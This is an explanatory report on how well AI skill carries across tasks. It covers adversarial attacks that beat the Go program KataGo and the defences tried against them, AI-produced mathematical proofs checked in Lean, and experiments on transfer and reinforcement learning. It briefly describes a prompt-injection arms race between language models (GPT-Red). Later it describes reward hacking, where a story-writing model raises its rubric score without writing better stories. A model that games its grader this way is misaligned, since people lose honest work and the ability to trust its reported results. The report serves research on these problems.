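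Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began with random play and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't inspect its internal numbers.

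The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary. It built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it, and then surrounded KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring but didn't, and lost all of it at once. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

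Searching more positions per move helped KataGo only a little. At 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, where KataGo plays far above the best human level, the ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. People have since used the attack against several other leading programs, which were trained separately from KataGo but had the same weakness.

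Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. A very high win rate over many normal games is weak evidence of how well a program plays in positions that normal opponents never create.

### Attempts to close the gap

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer was already starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, so they attacked the versions trained this way. They also trained an attacker and a defender of their own, alternating between the two for nine rounds. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They thought KataGo might be judging the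 safety of groups by a local rule that failed on large rings.

Each defended program faced a new or retrained attacker:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from more ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

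The defences made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, and the winner of the arms race beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But it had only learned to handle those particular rings. A slightly different shape inside the ring, which makes no real difference to a human player, was enough to defeat it again. Another attacker, which didn't use rings, got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

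The flaw persisted after a change of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that practises against an equal with the same habits may rarely meet a large ring and never learn to judge one. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or finding many more attacks to train on. The second idea was hard to carry out because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing system fails. It might need less computation because it doesn't train an attacker.

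The weakness apparently persists. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", making chaotic moves that slowly wear the program down. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke as saying this works even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is one player's account, not a measured result, but it agrees with the earlier experiments.

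### From one game to broadly trained models

The Go results are evidence that good average performance does not automatically make a system dependable. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easy to achieve there: the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and all the training is against an opponent. If large gaps in robustness remain in Go, an average score above the human level cannot rule them out in messier work.

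These programs provide little evidence, though, about whether skill transfers between tasks, because DeepMind trained each network on a single game. AlphaZero's narrowness results from that training and doesn't show that a network trained on thousands of subjects must be narrow too.

Broad training might also remove some weaknesses of the kind found in KataGo. A teacher can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few sentences, but KataGo cannot use an explanation. A language model can take in a written warning, and it may already have read about similar traps in other contexts. Language models may therefore have different weaknesses, and perhaps fewer for a given level of skill, but an attacker has far more possible inputs to try against a model that accepts any text than against a Go program.

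The closest comparison so far, *GPT-Red* (2026), is encouraging. It describes an arms race between language models in which one attacks and others defend. The attacks are prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a model reads to make it disobey its user. The defenders became steadily more resistant to attacks from outside their training, and using several defenders at once kept the attacker from settling on one narrow type of trick. However, KataGo's defenders also did well against existing attacks, but lost when somebody trained a new attacker specifically against the finished program.

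## Mathematics and theoretical computer science done by general-purpose models

Mathematics is far broader than Go, but it shares the features that made self-play work. Problems are stated exactly, an attempt takes only computing time, and a program can check the result. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). By late November, general-purpose models had found or helped find answers to several of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

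### From a problem to a checked proof

Nearly all of this work uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, as its checker. Lean dates to 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, one can write the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m* and their sum as 2(*k* + *m*). Lean accepts this because each step follows from the definition of "even" or from the rules of arithmetic. If someone typed 2(*km*) by mistake, Lean would reject the line, however persuasive the rest of the proof was. Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly two million lines of formal mathematics, according to Lean's website.

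A typical loop has four steps:

1. Someone chooses a problem and states it exactly, in ordinary mathematical language or in Lean.
2. The model tries lines of attack and writes out an argument. Many copies can do this at once.
3. The model translates the argument into Lean, which mathematicians call formalising it. Lean reports any step that does not follow, and the model repairs the gap or gives up on the idea.
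4. When every step passes, people confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted.

The loop can be very cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, found by an early version of its model Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the formal versions came last.

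A proof checker such as Lean makes a low success rate tolerable because it can pick out a valid proof from many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, then *k* attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *q* at 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Without a checker, a person would have to find about three correct proofs among 300 plausible documents. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent.

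Until recently the third step was the slow one. That changed quickly, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics. In May 2026 Meta released formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to contain many errors. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines, and experts accepted the result. By November the same job took 30 hours. Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood, and found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

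### What the models proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a breakdown under an outside force (f is not zero). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, allows a smooth outside force in its official statement of the breakdown problem. Such a proof leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force. It also concerns the equations, which only approximate real water.

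Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that Lean confirmed it. The search took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If every agent worked throughout, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

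On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from one agent and one prompt. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

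Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, so people had to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and repaired 14 others. Retraction Watch attributed the withdrawals to a sign error. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

Later that month AI overturned a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that takes 2^o(*n*) steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, as the square root of *n* does. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm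 for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. P versus NP remains open, because 2^o(*n*) steps can still be too many to count as fast.

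The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is above 1, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. The positions of its zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

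The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, more than eight times the length of Mathlib. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the right one, the files compile, they prove exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the individual tests. One independently written checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

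People still had to read the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how a formal statement of the hypothesis was added to Mathlib before any proof existed, so specialists had already reviewed it. The release also proves a generalised hypothesis about related functions, for which Alpöge's files supply their own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false by including genuine zeros in the wrong place, a whole column of them in one case and a single zero in the other. A mistake in the other direction would be more dangerous, because a statement that is too weak might be easy to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

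People contributed much more to some of these results than to others. Mathematicians steered the work on Navier–Stokes and on the early part of the Riemann proof. For the October batch and the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, people contributed little after posing the problems.

### How large the jump was

Famous examples can mislead because companies publicise their successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead takes a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them, and checks which ones mathematicians or AI have since resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times that record.

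A ranking by mentions favours old and famous problems, which are also the ones that AI companies most want to solve. That probably explains part of the gap between djbinder's 32% and the 9% in OpenAI's batch. The count also includes results that people reached with heavy help from AI, so it measures what people and AI achieve together. Looser counts are easier to inflate. A website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed the status of 111 from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed.

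djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single odd number that is the sum of its own proper divisors would settle a question that has been open since antiquity, and a computer can look for one by brute force. A proof that no such number exists would have to cover infinitely many cases, so a run of counterexamples might mean only that machines search faster. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade. In OpenAI's October batch the share was 21%, or 78 of 372.

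This is good evidence that AI's success goes beyond searching for exceptions. It's less informative about method, because the two kinds of result are hard to separate. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a certain kind of breakdown exists, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis consists of an algorithm.

### The same model that writes letters

DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch for each board game. The 2026 results came from general-purpose models, or unreleased versions of them, that can also write letters, program and hold a conversation. A single model produced October's results, which span most broad areas of mathematics, and it could draw on what people had written. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from a distant branch of mathematics.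 He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

So a system that is broad in other ways can produce superhuman results in one field, which the game programs could not show. Only controlled experiments can settle whether training on mathematics made these models better at anything else.

A model doing mathematics is also not exposed to the kind of failure that defeated the Go program KataGo. An opponent can search for a position in which a Go program blunders, but a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it. A model can therefore fail at nine problems out of ten and still transform mathematics, though that failure rate would be unacceptable in a job such as accounting.

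### A race for better curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. One solution is (3, 5). The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is another solution, and further steps of this kind produce infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in this way, apart from a finite set of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Until August 2026, the record was a curve of rank at least 29.

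In September, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that mathematicians had spent years searching for curves with more independent points, and that Claude beat their record in days. *Rank ≥ 31* (Alpöge and Howell, 2026) lists 31 independent points on one curve. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li then found a curve with 32, described in *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), and theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on 17 October that the three held the record again.

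High-rank elliptic curves are easy to check, since anyone can put the points into the equation and test whether they are independent. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a Quanta Magazine report from November 2026, points out that the AI-assisted searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so AI extended a known method. The searches did not settle whether ranks can grow without limit, because no finite list of examples could.

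This is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because the report came out on 19 November and Alpöge released the Riemann proof the next day. It is better evidence that fast search and new theory can advance at different rates within one subject.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It replaces a factor of log *n* in the running time with log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999. For a signal with a billion samples, that changes the factor by less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson does expect practical benefits once people understand the new ideas, which takes time. Shorter proofs may help. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a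 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

### The cost of a specification

Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, accepts the mathematical results but argues that they are little guide to how models will do at other work. The main obstacle is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies its grader without doing what people wanted. Kruer thinks the only real cure is a rigorous specification, a description of the desired result exact enough for a machine to check. In pure mathematics, the theorem's statement already serves as the specification, and mathematicians have examined it for decades. In most other fields, somebody would have to write one. Few people know both the field and how to write specifications, and their work can cost more than the job itself. The alternative is human review, but reviewers cannot keep pace with what models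 produce and can be fooled by a clever fake.

Kruer's best example is chip design. A typical processor project has about three engineers on specification and validation for every one on design, and some projects have five. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did all the design instantly would speed up the three-to-one project by only a third and the five-to-one project by a fifth. But validation involves a lot of running tests and tracing faults, which is checkable work that AI could take over too. The calculation therefore supports Kruer only for the work those engineers do in deciding what the chip should do.

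Mathematics fits the argument imperfectly. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, but only 1,939 (about 3%) have a statement in Lean. Erdős left some problems so vague that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website devoted to Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible meaning. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof. A model can evidently find new mathematics from an exact statement in ordinary language, though experts then have to read the proof.

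Models are also starting to write the specifications. Axiom's formalisations, which include the Stacks Project, a huge algebraic geometry textbook, satisfied independent experts. This weakens Kruer's claim that the cost must stay high, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the textbook already defined every term. A hospital that wants "better discharge letters" still has to decide what it means by "better".

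Software security is a useful test because most widely used programs have no full formal specification. *Q* (2026), a web report on how far AI has accelerated discovery, examined reports of security flaws. For cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, most of the additional flaws disclosed in 2026 were credited to AI. For Firefox and Microsoft's products, AI accounted for only a small share of the rise. A working attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists, so nobody had to specify everything cURL should do. A test that is accurate and easy to run can therefore serve the purpose that Kruer assigns to a specification, even when it covers only one kind of failure.

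Where no such test is available, the record fits Kruer's view better. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and powerful processors, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. They may have done so because they lacked a specification or because the problems were hard, and the result does not show that people would have done better.

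The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come with a client's brief in ordinary language, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at about four in ten. Kruer holds that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those in their training. Such a high success rate on varied work is hard to reconcile with that view unless the training covered much of the work. But the client has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to identify which of the model's attempts succeeded.

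## Training experiments: does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Researchers can test Kruer's claim that models generalise well only to tasks very close to their training. They start with copies of a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little training on particular tasks. They train one copy on task A and give another, the control, either no extra training or training on something else. They then test both on tasks B and C. If the copy trained on mathematics scores 40% on a programming test and the control scores 30%, the mathematics training caused the difference. Comparing finished products can't establish this, because two scores may rise together when the developer has trained for both.

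Even in a well-controlled experiment, a higher score on task B may mean only that the model has learned how to answer test questions. Base models often ramble or never state a final answer, and training on almost any task can fix that.

### A puzzle program that fails on easy puzzles

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The model's vocabulary has 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each training example lists the 16 squares of a scrambled board, then the tile to move at each step, then a full stop once the tiles are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with an ordinary algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next symbol.

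On 3,000 new random boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact solution 2,996 times and solved two more in a different way. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has about ten trillion possible boards and the training data covered one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

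The training data explains this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. Every training solution does pass through a board one move from the end, and the model almost always gets that last move right when it has played the moves before it. But it lacked examples that started there. It had learned a procedure that works from nearly any random start, but not the simple idea of putting the tiles in order and then stopping.

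For this model, a task is hard when it differs from the training data, even if a six-year-old would find it easy. Testing the model on additional random boards would not have revealed the problem.

### Imitation and practice

Bhatia's model learned by imitating solutions, but models can also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the choice between the two methods affects transfer.

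They first compared more than 20 openly available models trained to reason, mostly with mathematics. For each test, they divided the model's gain over its base model by the base model's score. They averaged these relative gains within each group of tests, then expressed the average as a percentage of the average gain in mathematics. If mathematics scores rise by 50% and programming scores by 10%, this "transferability index" is 20 for programming. A negative index means that the other skill got worse. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other skills, but models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than models trained on worked solutions.

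Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They trained one copy to imitate correct worked solutions written by a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, with a reward for the right final answer. Each row below averages four tests.

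| Average score (%) | Base model | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the middle row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Training on worked solutions badly damaged some everyday skills. The model's score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and its score for spotting false statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 70.0 and 40.7. This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already produces, while training on worked solutions pushes it to imitate someone else's. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than training on worked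 solutions did.

Two tests inflate the average gains from transfer. In the middle row, most of the improvement comes from a single planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6 to 37.5 with worked solutions and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning. In the bottom row, most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from one test of answering questions in conversation, on which the base model scored only 10. Practising mathematics therefore helped with programming and science, but on tasks that need little reasoning, its main benefit was that it did not make the model worse.

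### Which subjects gain from practice elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied six kinds of checkable task: mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles, working out what a program does without running it, and answering questions from tables. They trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 problems of each kind, then tested every copy on all six. A 32-billion-parameter model gave very similar results.

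Training the model on other tasks readily improved its scores in mathematics, programming and science, but its scores in logic, program tracing and work with tables improved much only with training on those tasks themselves. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any training in reasoning brings that knowledge out. They suggest the data included less about the other three, so the model still had to learn them.

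Training on other subjects raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but it raised them much less on hard tests in those two subjects and hardly at all on the hardest tests. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems in the training data, the score on a competition test rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

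The starkest contrast is on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. A 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on mathematics scored 89.8% on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, and 0.5% on the puzzles. A model of the same size trained on all six kinds of task scored 86.0% on MATH500 and 45.2% on the puzzles. Part of the gap on the puzzles may be due to the mathematics model's unfamiliarity with the required answer format, but this is still the kind of result the narrow view predicts.

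Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the correct solution from several candidates. Training on mathematics made a model better at picking correct programs, but training on programs helped little in mathematics.

However, training on a mixture of all six kinds of task usually worked as well as specialised training, and sometimes better. The tasks hardly interfered with one another, at least when there were only six kinds. A developer who wants a broad model can therefore keep adding subjects, even if each one needs its own practice material.

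### New abilities or more frequent ones

Reinforcement learning may only bring out knowledge the base model already has, rather than teach it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Averaging the two problems gives:

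| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times better on a single attempt, but the base model does better given 100 attempts because it will probably solve the second problem at least once.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found that most of those problems had at least one sound solution. Training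 on a stronger model's solutions raised the score at every number of attempts. That method added new abilities here, although it damaged everyday skills in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

This matters for the cumulative view because if training only sharpens abilities a model already has, the gains will eventually run out. That limit may be distant, though. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the trained models' success rate on the first attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate with 256 attempts. Sharpening is also valuable wherever no checker can pick out a rare correct answer from many attempts.

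The early experiments may have stopped too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training reached new kinds of solution, and it offers an explanation for both results. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of an option roughly in proportion to how often the model already tries it. Suppose a model uses a decent method 60% of the time, a bad one 39% and an excellent one 1%. Early training mostly moves probability from the bad method to the decent one. Once the decent method is close to 100%, it has little room left to grow, and occasional successes with the excellent method start to shift probability towards it. The range of solutions would therefore shrink at first and expand later. But if the excellent method becomes too rare in the first stage, the model never tries it and the range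 doesn't expand.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run of this sort, which used about 16,000 processor-hours to train a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Score gains ranged from 13.9% in programming to 54.8% in logic puzzles. But these are single-attempt scores in subjects the model had practised, so they aren't a direct answer to Yue and colleagues.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. On zebra puzzles, trained models of both sizes could solve more than their base models, even with many attempts.

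Experiments from 2026 also gave mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter model whose success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose by 2.1 points, while its rate of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts and found that the trained models' lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, so training had mostly made facts the models already knew easier to retrieve.

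The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's earlier training and on the training target. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning only sharpened a model that had already studied solutions to the same questions, but it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 for an early version of the model that hadn't seen them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the quantity that training maximises, and the resulting model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one could solve.

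Agents, which can look things up between steps, give the best evidence of expansion. In the hardest task category in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent was slightly worse than the base model on one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better over 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Sharpening would produce the opposite pattern. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than the others here, to search for information, and the trained model's best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. But 16 is a low number of attempts, and in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the base model needed more than that to overtake the trained one.

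Sharpening thus seems to be the usual result of standard methods on short, familiar problems, not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. New abilities seem more likely when the task is unfamiliar, the model is larger, or the model can interact with something.

### From mathematics to conversation

A program can check the answers to all these tests. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the main question by testing whether training on mathematics improves open-ended conversation, and vice versa.

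They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the grader separately. The prompts were competition mathematics, checkable questions from many subjects, ordinary chat requests, or mixtures of these. The grader was either a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one, or a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences that scores the whole reply without access to the correct answer. The last two columns show results from tests of open-ended conversation.

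| Practice | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics practice improved conversation, though less than chat practice did. Its gain was 45% as large on AlpacaEval and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. But more practice on checkable tasks might not close the rest of the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the copy that had practised only mathematics. The two teams used different training recipes, so the comparison is rough.

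A language model judged the conversations, and it may favour a copy trained to please another language model. To check for one obvious bias, Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, and the chat-trained copy still led 77.0 to 62.8.

More surprisingly, practising chat improved mathematics and programming about as much as practising mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where mathematics practice helped slightly more. Ordinary chat requests probably don't teach much competition mathematics. More likely, both kinds of practice bring out ability that the base model already had. If so, a rise in mathematics scores is little evidence of what the practice taught.

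A low starting score can also make transfer look larger than it is. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find counterexamples to false theorems. The model's MATH500 score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of this gain may be recovery from a test set-up that suited the untrained model badly, since Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for a base model of the same family and size before any such training.

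### Training on judgment with rubrics

If skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly, developers can train models directly on tasks that require judgment. One approach uses a rubric, a written list of marking criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classes each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A language model marks each criterion yes or no, and a formula combines the marks. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the pitfalls avoided, divided by the total weight.

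For example, a rubric for a reply about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining why, and 2 for not guessing the diagnosis. A reply that advises calling an ambulance but doesn't explain why or guess the diagnosis earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

Rubrics are open to reward hacking, the problem Kruer raised. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories against a fixed rubric. Its rubric scores kept rising, but its stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps when compared with the original model's. When they trained on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, the model kept getting better at that criterion, but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

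Their solution is based on the idea that it's easier to recognise the better of two stories than to write it. The model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the training adds another criterion and gives it half the total weight, so the model never has long to exploit any one of them.

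With this method, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred the trained model's story to the original's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, a separately trained model improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. The story-writing method worked better in larger models. In automated comparisons, the trained version beat its base model 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

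Size still mattered more than training. The trained 4-billion-parameter model won only 27.9% of its comparisons with an untrained 14-billion-parameter model, up from 1.8% before training.

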